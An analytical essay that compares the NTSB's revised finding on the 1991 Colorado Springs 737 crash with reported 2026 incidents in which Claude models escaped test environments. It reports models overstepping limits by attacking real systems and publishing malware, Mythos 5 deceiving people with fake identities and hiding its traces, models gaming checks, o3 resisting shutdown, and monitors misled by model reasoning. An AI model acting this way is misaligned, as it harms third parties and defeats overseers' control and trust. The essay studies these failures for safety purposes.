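On 3 March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Colorado Springs to land rolled to the right, pitched nose down and crashed within seconds, killing all 25 people aboard. Twenty-one months later the National Transportation Safety Board adopted its report, *United Airlines Flight 585, Boeing 737-291, N999UA, Uncontrolled Collision With Terrain*, which gave two likely explanations without choosing between them. The plane's controls may have had a fault, or the plane may have flown into a *rotor*, a horizontal whirl of air that can form when strong winds cross mountains.

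There was some evidence for both explanations. A witness had seen rotor clouds in the area 10 to 15 minutes before the crash. Investigators also found anomalies in the system that moved the rudder, the hinged part of the tail fin that swings a plane's nose left or right, but the pilots could easily have countered any of them with their other controls. Knowing the rudder's position would have helped greatly to settle the question, but the flight recorder did not record it.

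At least one group had focused on the right part, the rudder's valve. *737s*, a collection of documents on the crash by the campaigner Dunham, lists an August 1991 letter in which the machinists' union explained how parts of the valve had jammed. The board was also concerned about the valve and made recommendations on its design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1992.

In September 1994, another 737 suddenly rolled over on approach and crashed, this time near Pittsburgh, far from the Rockies, killing 132 people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1992 a rudder fault and a rotor seemed equally likely, and that a second such loss of control within a few years had a 1 in 3 chance if 737s had a rudder fault and a 1 in 50 chance if they didn't. The Pittsburgh crash would then raise the probability of a rudder fault from 50 to 94 percent. In June 1996, the crew of an Eastwind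 Airlines 737 near Richmond, Virginia, had similar trouble but landed safely, which gave investigators an intact plane and two pilots to interview.

The valve that controlled the rudder had two slides, one inside the other, which directed hydraulic fluid. In tests, engineers fed hot fluid into a chilled valve, and the outer slide jammed. A Boeing engineer who studied the results found that the inner slide could then travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way. The rudder would move opposite to the direction the pilot wanted, and pressing harder on the pedal would not help.

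Few other institutions in the table corrected themselves as openly as the NTSB did over the crash of Flight 585 at Colorado Springs. In March 1999 the board concluded that a rotor was very unlikely to have caused the crash. Computer simulations, the cockpit recording and studies of the pilots' behaviour all fitted a reversed rudder. The NTSB's amended report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), names the rudder reversal as the probable cause. It marks new and revised passages with bars in the margin, and gives results from a new rotor model proposed by Boeing alongside the board's own simulations.

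The board had made no diagnosis of the Flight 585 crash in 1992, so it had none to revise. Still, the finding on the rudder came four and a half years after the Pittsburgh crash, and a less persistent agency might not have returned to Flight 585 once it had explained the newer accident. According to the NTSB, Boeing redesigned the valve and replaced it in all 737s operating in the United States.

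### A safety board for cyberattacks

In 2021 Harvard's Belfer Center held a workshop on whether cybersecurity could copy this system. Its report, *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, found that investigators rarely examine or report the failure of security products, including tools that miss attacks they exist to detect. The report also criticises the habit of looking for a single root cause. Aviation investigators list contributing factors instead, because a well-designed system seldom fails for one reason. In one of the report's examples, a software company blamed an outage on one engineer but never explained why the engineer had made the change in that way.

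When an explanation lists several factors, investigators can also strike out one without withdrawing the whole account, an advantage the workshop did not stress. But responsibility can get lost in a long list, as happened after the Iberian blackout.

Workshop participants also recognised a limit to the analogy: attackers, unlike bad weather, adapt to the defences they meet. Some wanted investigators to consider safeguards that a company could have had but lacked, while others feared this would invite speculation.

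The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, after an executive order by President Joe Biden. An agency of the Department of Homeland Security managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to compel testimony. The workshop had expected the board to start with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign discovered in 2020, but the board never reviewed that case. It published three reports, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software (2022), on the hacking group Lapsus$ (2023) and on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service (2024).

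A review board can press a company to correct its explanation, as happened with Microsoft. In September 2023 Microsoft published its account of how hackers had obtained a key that let them read American officials' email. It said the key had most probably leaked through a file saved when a program crashed, but that it no longer had the logs to prove this. In November Microsoft acknowledged to the review board that the account was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. How the hackers got the key remained unknown, and preserving the logs might have done more than any review to answer that question.

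In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, halfway through the board's investigation of Chinese hacking. The dismissal memo, which ended memberships of several advisory committees, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the deputy secretary of Homeland Security said the department would reconstitute the board "at the right time". Four Democratic senators urged it to do so that May.

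The Cyber Safety Review Board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, American air traffic and a classified network at the National Security Agency all suffered outages within six days. Officials said that these were not attacks, and the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, allowed that such "self-serving explanations" might be accurate but thought them hard to trust without an independent check. The explanations may well be right, since routers and updates fail far more often than sabotage occurs. In the same week, members of both parties proposed a new review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

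Congress created the NTSB by law, whereas the review board was created by presidential order and funded by a department. Its members were independent enough to criticise one of the government's largest software suppliers, but they were dismissed with a single memo.

### Objections to the comparison

Leaving a verdict open can delay safety measures. More than 3,000 Boeing 737s were in use around the world when the NTSB pressed for another look at the rudder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*. A finding against the rudder in 1992 might have led airlines to replace the valve sooner and to train pilots for a jam, which the crew at Pittsburgh had not been trained to handle. But given the evidence in 1992, that finding would have been a guess, and the board might as easily have blamed the wind, which would have drawn attention away from the valve.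 Regulators can avoid some of this delay by acting on every serious possible cause before anyone knows which is right. The 1992 recommendations began to do this but evidently did not go far enough.

Independence does not guarantee competence either. The judge who ruled against Lee Castleton had no stake in Horizon and still concluded that it worked. The only people who understand a machine often have an interest in the outcome of an investigation, so investigators cannot simply exclude them. Even the NTSB relied on a Boeing engineer for part of its explanation of the rudder.

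The table's most serious weakness is that it includes only explanations that eventually changed. Suppose independent bodies and bodies with a conflict of interest each start with 50 wrong explanations, and the independent bodies correct 80 percent of theirs while the others correct only 20 percent. A historian would find 40 corrections from the first group and 10 from the second, and could compare how long they took, but would not see the 40 mistakes that the second group never corrected. The table therefore probably makes conflicts of interest look less harmful than they are. It can also include cases where a wrong explanation replaced a correct one and nobody has yet overturned it.

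Flight 585 nearly remained unexplained. When the NTSB amended its report on the crash in 2001, it still listed the causes of three older crashes, which had killed 122 people in 1969, 1970 and 1974, as undetermined. The board's rules allowed it to reopen those cases at any time, but no later failure on another plane had explained any of them.

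## The 2026 Claude intrusions: a first diagnosis revised within six weeks

The NTSB took ten years to find the cause of the Flight 585 crash. In 2026 Anthropic took 41 days to revise its explanation of why its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, even though it was judging its own product and the revision made that product look worse.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 runs of its own security tests two days later, and within a day it had found three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular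 they did have it, and neither company had noticed.

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A *harness* is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had looked for the flag, as the exercise required, and Anthropic thought they believed the real systems they reached were part of the simulation. Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable, given what it had told the models. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real.

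Anthropic hedged this diagnosis and promised to update it, but the post already contained evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs. In all four, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to the view that the internet was simulated. If false information about the internet had been the whole problem, the models should have stopped once they worked out the truth.

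### The accounts of August and September

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* kept operational failure as part of the diagnosis and added two problems with the models themselves. These were *motivated reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence to reach a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic was still unsure how far the models had worked out that the internet was real, and whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that it was.

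Anthropic published the full retraction nine days later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company now called the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and classed both as misalignment. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still thought the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, so the revision added misalignment as a cause and kept the unsealed environments as another.

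Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, the earliest of the four. The July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a batch of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but the search was not fully independent, because Claude was looking for misconduct by other versions of Claude.

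| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public repository of Python code, and used credentials leaked by one of the systems that installed it | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems after its assigned target shut down | Part of a sealed replica of the internet, and near the end a real company |
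| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Fifteen outside systems installed its package in less than an hour, before PyPI removed it. All fifteen probably belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malicious code. Anthropic studied this run in the most depth and published its transcript.

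### The same evidence, in and out of context

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only three, about 1 percent, as real. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

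Some of that gap is reasonable, because a copy that sees one result on its own does not know that somebody has promised there is no internet, and the promise was a fair reason to doubt an ambiguous sign. But the gap is too big for the promise to explain easily. If the two sets of percentages cover the same items, at least 51 percent of the items were judged real in isolation and simulated during the run, because 79 and 72 add up to 51 more than 100. The model would then have misread at least about 65 percent of the items that pointed to the truth. In Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias, when 79 percent of signals are correct, a misreading rate above 37 percent is enough for more evidence to strengthen a wrong belief on average.

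Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, around the 70th of its 1,881 actions, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400. The model acknowledged the possibility less often over this period even though it kept receiving signs that the internet was real.

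When a transcript gets too long, the model replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Late in the transcript, after the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped to about 40 percent. The summary may have worked a little like the fresh observer at Three Mile Island. But the share had fallen to zero just after the first compaction, so losing the history does not reliably help.

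This is lock-in inside a single run. The model began by diagnosing everything it could reach as simulated, and it kept that diagnosis despite good evidence against it. It reached the real internet at about action 30. At action 81 it wrote that a sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", but at action 82 it decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation after all. When security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. Like Rudolph's fixated anaesthetists, it never ran systematic tests to settle the matter.

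The comparison is limited because an official who defends an old explanation may fear for a job or a reputation, and nothing similar is known to apply to Mythos 5. A simpler explanation for its bias is that accepting the internet as real would have meant giving up its chosen route to the flag.

### Changing the evidence changed the words

Anthropic then reran the model from selected points after editing what it had just seen. At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Showing it genuine-looking signs of a real system at that point raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it went ahead with the plan in about 45 percent of runs, whatever the evidence. At an earlier point, before it had done any harm, it took actions outside the test environment in roughly 74 to 89 percent of reruns, again with no significant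 difference between the edits.

This result is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If the model had attacked because it thought the target was simulated, making it doubt the simulation should have reduced the attacks. When Anthropic instead inserted a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the model did take account of whether the target was real, but it stopped only when it was nearly certain that it was, and it carried on with far less certainty that the target was simulated.

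The model's own estimates show why this was reckless. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that it was dealing with real outsiders at 5 percent. Suppose solving a simulated exercise is worth 1 point and attacking a real target costs $H$ points. The expected value of going ahead is

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times H$$

which is negative once $H$ exceeds 19. Almost anyone would rate an attack on a real software repository as more than 19 times as bad as a solved puzzle is good. Even if the 5 percent had been a fair reading of the evidence, the model should have stopped.

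When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite the 5 percent, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent. Similarly, in 56 percent of the cases where it had admitted some risk of harm and was asked the same question, it then said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7 percent of them.

Reminders worked for a short time. In these reruns, the model never stopped without one. When Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, 55 percent after one further turn of its own activity, 45 percent after two, and 40 percent after three. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions make it more likely to continue, and that this momentum also influenced how it interpreted the evidence. An instruction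 at the start of a run lasting thousands of actions may therefore have little effect by the end, though Anthropic tested only gaps of up to three turns.

### A monitor that accepted the explanation

Companies also use AI models to read transcripts and flag dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested one such monitor, which reviews runs after they finish, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

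The monitor was not an independent check, because it relied on the model's own account. Removing the model's reasoning from the monitor's input gives it something like the direct sensor data that NORAD's officers had in 1979, but this would not help in every case. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written it down. The actions alone looked too much like an ordinary exercise to trigger the alarm.

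Anthropic found that the filters it built to stop misuse of its released models would have blocked all three of the main incidents, but it had switched such filters off for these tests. After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors that watch for escapes and can stop an action before it happens, and these also caught the behaviour reliably.

### Three models that failed differently

The internal research model showed more concern than Mythos 5. After its target shut down, it reasoned and ran tests at length about whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It had judged 31 percent of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real internet, while separate copies of the model judged 66 percent that way. When questioned, it conceded at least partly in every answer that its reasoning had been biased. It also had a reason to keep looking for targets, since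 its instructions gave it no way to end the task. When Anthropic added an approved way to quit if the environment had failed, the model quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target down.

This was also the model whose decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but the September experiments undercut that optimism. When the researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are closely linked, the model might carry on indefinitely.

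When asked whether the target was a real operating company, Opus 4.7 said yes in 89 percent of answers, and in 75 percent it also said it had permission to access the system. It had inferred that permission from the company's name and from being able to reach the site. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the site in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and nearly all of that was only reading. An instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A prompt naming the permitted targets, which is an operational remedy, might well have prevented this incident. But the model raised the question of ownership or permission on its own in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

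The case of the early Opus 4.6 model fits the July diagnosis best. After breaking its own target, the model tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than the others, though the model later entered a third party's machine and almost never considered that the owner might be unconnected to the exercise.

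Giving all four incidents a single diagnosis was a mistake, because the same open connection led one model to read evidence in a biased way and another to make a careless assumption about permission. These problems need different fixes.

### The British test, with the internet on purpose

If the open connection explained the behaviour, models should behave properly when the connection is intentional. Within days of Anthropic's search, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested this without planning to. It ran a security exercise in late July with internet access deliberately enabled. On 4 August it disclosed that models had acted against real people and organisations, as its *Incident Report* describes.

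AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. Ten runs included unsanctioned actions, and AISI counted 19 such actions in all. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. After someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

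The misconfiguration that Anthropic blamed in July was absent here, so it cannot be necessary for this kind of behaviour. The contrast between models in the same exercise also suggests that something in Mythos 5 contributed. But the test does not isolate the model's role. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had also switched off the usual misuse filters and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. It accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Yet Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

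The transcripts also complicate the idea that the models were simply deceived about the internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model thought it more likely that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers as part of the test. A model can accept evidence that one part of its environment is real and still treat another part as fake. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own simulations of such exercises. In 24 percent of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it described the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

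### Sixteen corrections and an order not to attack

AISI then ran its own experiments, published on 23 October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 would have been working from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses. With about four added facts, the model mostly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

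Anthropic's experiments had shown that evidence changed what the model said more than what it did, and the British experiments show this more clearly, and not only for Mythos 5. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they had said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

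Some of Mythos 5's reasoning violated Bayes' rule. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI too. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it favours neither explanation, like the smoke over New York in 2003. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid justification, all of which favoured a simulated maintainer, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. If the model had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have pointed the other way.

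Anthropic published its own assessment of the British incident on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes it as calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That is harsher than Anthropic's September verdict on the four earlier incidents, which found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models. Those findings covered only the four incidents, and Anthropic had put off assessing the British one. But AISI had already reported cover-up and cooperation by the same model five weeks before, so anyone who read only the September document would have had too mild a picture of Mythos 5.

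### Weak findings and no single cause

The September document is frank about its weak points. Its least certain findings come from tools that try to read a model's internal state, one of which turns patterns of activity inside the model into sentences. In 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, this tool's output suggested they were real. The model may have known they were real without saying so, but the tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. Phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" also have an innocent explanation, since the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time.

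When questioned, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers given right after a dangerous action and 17 percent of those given after other actions, a difference too small to show much. It did so in 27 percent of answers when told that no operator would read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model holds back when it expects people to read its answers, but does not consider the effect large.

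The comparisons with newer models are hard to interpret for a different reason. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. The later Opus 5.5 never attacked in experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, but they think part of the improvement may come from the model noticing more often that its alignment is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from this or from better training. If it comes from noticing the tests, as the institute suspects, good test results are weaker evidence of how the models behave when they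 think the situation is real.

Anthropic looked for a root cause in Mythos 5's training and did not find one. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of training episodes early on and 2.0 percent late, so training did not seem to reward the habit directly. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the website or application was simulated. It was right about the simulation, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may make its models tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

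Anthropic is now reasonably confident that it was a mistake to leave one kind of task out of Mythos 5's training. A legitimate obstacle made these tasks impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with the tasks and one without. Staff preferred using the version without them, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, the company trained a mid-training copy on more of these tasks and tested it in scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. However, the copy had scored 5.2 before this extra training, and the released model had improved on that score without the tasks, so their absence explains at most part of the problem.

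Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks, in which a model can earn its reward by cheating, contributed to the incidents. It trained an Opus model on 80 such tasks, and that model attacked Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs in a simulation of the OpenAI incident. No production model, including Mythos 5, did so. The experiment shows that such training can produce reckless behaviour, but not that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

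The results also only partly support the claim that biased reasoning has declined from model to model. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 scored best on the biased-reasoning test, but Mythos 5 scored worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

### How well Anthropic corrected itself

The runs took place between January and July, but nobody examined the evidence in Anthropic's transcripts until July. The time to doubt was then probably a few days, since the July post shows that staff already had misgivings about how far Mythos 5 had gone. The time to revision was about six weeks, most of which the company seems to have spent on experiments, so the delay looks more like checking than lock-in. Anthropic's mistake came earlier, when it published a conclusion about what the models believed before testing it. It blamed its wish to disclose quickly, but it could have disclosed the intrusions just as quickly and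 left the cause open, as ENTSO-E did in its first report on the Iberian blackout.

It helped that Anthropic kept full transcripts and could rerun its models from any point in them, whereas investigators of a reactor accident cannot rerun the accident. Anthropic had also labelled its account provisional. The day after the September document appeared, Anthropic also corrected that document's figures for how long the malicious package had stayed online and how many systems the internal research model had entered.

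Meanwhile, outsiders had started to use the first diagnosis. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after the July post, McKerchar compared the incidents to OpenAI's, which he had called a containment story, and thought the lessons were the same. In August the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned readers not to treat the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as the same, but distinguished them by which controls had failed. Such advice on containment was and remains sound, but a reader who relied on it alone would have missed that the models needed repair too. The September revision got some notice, for instance in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

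A developer is more believable when it blames its own model than when it blames a contractor's configuration, because blaming its own model goes against its interests. This supports the central finding of biased reasoning and recklessness, which the British institute, AISI, also reached. The developer and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their conclusions were not fully independent, but AISI had no model to defend. The same reasoning gives less support to the September document's reassuring claims that the incidents involve no new kind of misalignment and that current training methods can probably deal with it, since those claims favor the developer.

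METR was to check the whole account under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December, it does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents. Its one related publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. There also does not yet seem to be an outside reanalysis of the published Mythos 5 transcript that disputes Anthropic's reading.

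## How to tell confusion from intent in a misbehaving model

Anthropic took about six weeks to establish that its models had been reckless as well as misinformed about the internet. Any developer whose model does harm has to make a similar distinction, because confusion and intent can produce the same act. Investigators try to tell them apart by changing one condition, rerunning the model and checking whether it still does the same thing.

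### Six explanations for one act

Suppose that a model working as a programmer deletes the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, opens with this example. The model may have wanted to escape oversight, or it may have deleted the code to make the system faster. At least six explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Condition to change | Result if the explanation is right |
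|---|---|---|
| Faulty set-up | Repair the tool or software around the model | The act stops under the same instructions |
| Unclear instructions | State which instruction takes priority | The act stops, even if obeying costs the model more |
| Manipulation by outside text | Delete the planted text | The act stops |
| Shortcut learned in training | Change who checks the work, or what earns credit | A crude habit continues, while a flexible one varies with the checking |
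| Belief that it is only a test | Add proof that the setting is real | The act becomes rarer |
| A goal of the model's own | Make the act useless for that goal | The act stops, though clear instructions alone may not stop it |

One test result can fit several explanations. For example, testers planted false and defamatory claims about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model made up different results, which looked like deception. Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to manipulate it, and had learned in training to ignore such attempts. Deleting the text would have stopped the fabrication, even though the model was resisting what it took for manipulation.

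Some models behave better when they suspect a test. But the essay describes Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then misbehaved on purpose, apparently because they thought the test called for it.

Shortcuts are hard to classify because training can produce both crude habits and flexible ones. *Task gaming* means appearing to complete a task without completing it. *Why do models task game* describes an experiment in which models were told to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, and to undo their changes if they failed. A program on the machine compared the new charts with the old ones, but the automatic checks on submitted work did not.

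In one run, DeepSeek v4 Pro noted several times that nothing would check how the charts looked, and it twice undid changes that spoiled them. It then submitted a version that met the time limit but matched the original output by only 7.7 percent, and it didn't mention the mismatch when describing its work. The model did something like this in 2 of 77 runs. Further tests showed that its gaming depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A crude habit would not vary with these beliefs, so "it learned a bad shortcut" is not always a harmless explanation.

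### Why the answer decides the remedy

If the model deleted its monitor by mistake, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them would probably be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures. The Alignment Forum essay calls the work of telling these cases apart *model forensics*. It defines a mistake as harm the model causes without realising it, and misalignment as knowingly acting against the user's intent.

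These definitions do not cover recklessness like that of Mythos 5, which was aware of the risk but did not know it was doing harm.

The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have less alarming causes. The cases were chosen to make that point, so they can't show how often the innocent explanation is right. Some of the ten are also less innocent than they look. For example, Anthropic traced overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview to an excessive drive to complete the user's task, which sounds much like the recklessness Anthropic later classed as misalignment in other Claude models.

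In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt for solving maths problems and instead wrote the answers to the practice questions into it. It stopped when the software made it state after every step whether it risked doing this. The essay concludes that the model had shown poor judgement. But reminders also stopped Mythos 5 for a while, so stopping after a reminder is weak evidence that a model was careless rather than knowingly misbehaving.

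Researchers also investigated Kimi K2 Thinking more carefully, asking it to add an automatic check for a common kind of programming error and then save its changes. The existing code was full of these errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could fix them all or bypass the check, and in 13 percent of runs it bypassed the check. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

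The researchers first tested whether the model was leaving errors alone out of laziness. When they reduced the number of errors, it took this shortcut less often, as expected of a lazy model. When they asked it what somebody else should do in its position, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task. To test whether it would hide what it had done, they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

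Passing such a test is only modest evidence of innocence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a bad motive would try to hide its work in 60 percent of such tests, and an innocent model never would. If an investigator starts at even odds, a pass lowers the probability of a bad motive from 50 percent to $0.4/1.4$, or 29 percent. The essay acknowledges this limit and suggests collecting several pieces of evidence that don't share the same weaknesses. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, has six simulated tasks for investigators to practise on.

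### The records an investigator needs

Investigators can test rival explanations only if someone has kept the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method that aviation and other dangerous industries use to trace an accident through its chain of causes. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and surrounding software. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Both can lead to *cognitive errors*, where the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a bad decision or carries out a good one badly. The term describes observable failures and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

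Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without any action by the user. The surrounding software's failure to filter out the instructions was a system factor, and the attacker's email was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is unknown. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or it may have recognised an outsider's command and obeyed it anyway. We would need the detailed logs to tell which, and the public advisories left them out.

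Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies put some records in every incident report and keep more sensitive ones for investigators:

| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times |
| System documentation | Exact model and software versions, settings such as random seeds | Training details, a log of changes, secure access to the same version |
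| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do | The agent's actions, the tool's responses and errors, its state before and after |

Companies delete logs to save money and protect privacy. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. If the 30-day limit had applied to its own security tests, Anthropic would have deleted the records of the January 2026 intrusion months before anyone looked for it.

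Logs alone may not be enough to rerun an incident. The Alignment Forum essay adds that investigators need copies of the files the model was working on. If the model used a live website, they may have to simulate its responses with another model, which introduces a new source of error.

### Models that resisted shutdown

In July 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models had prevented a computer from shutting down. Each model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the machine would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sometimes refused, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

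One explanation was that the models wanted to survive. Palisade tested this by warning them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down, and all the models it tested resisted shutdown more often. But Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fiction, and one of its researchers commented under the post that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation. Critics offered the simpler explanation that the instructions told the models to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing.

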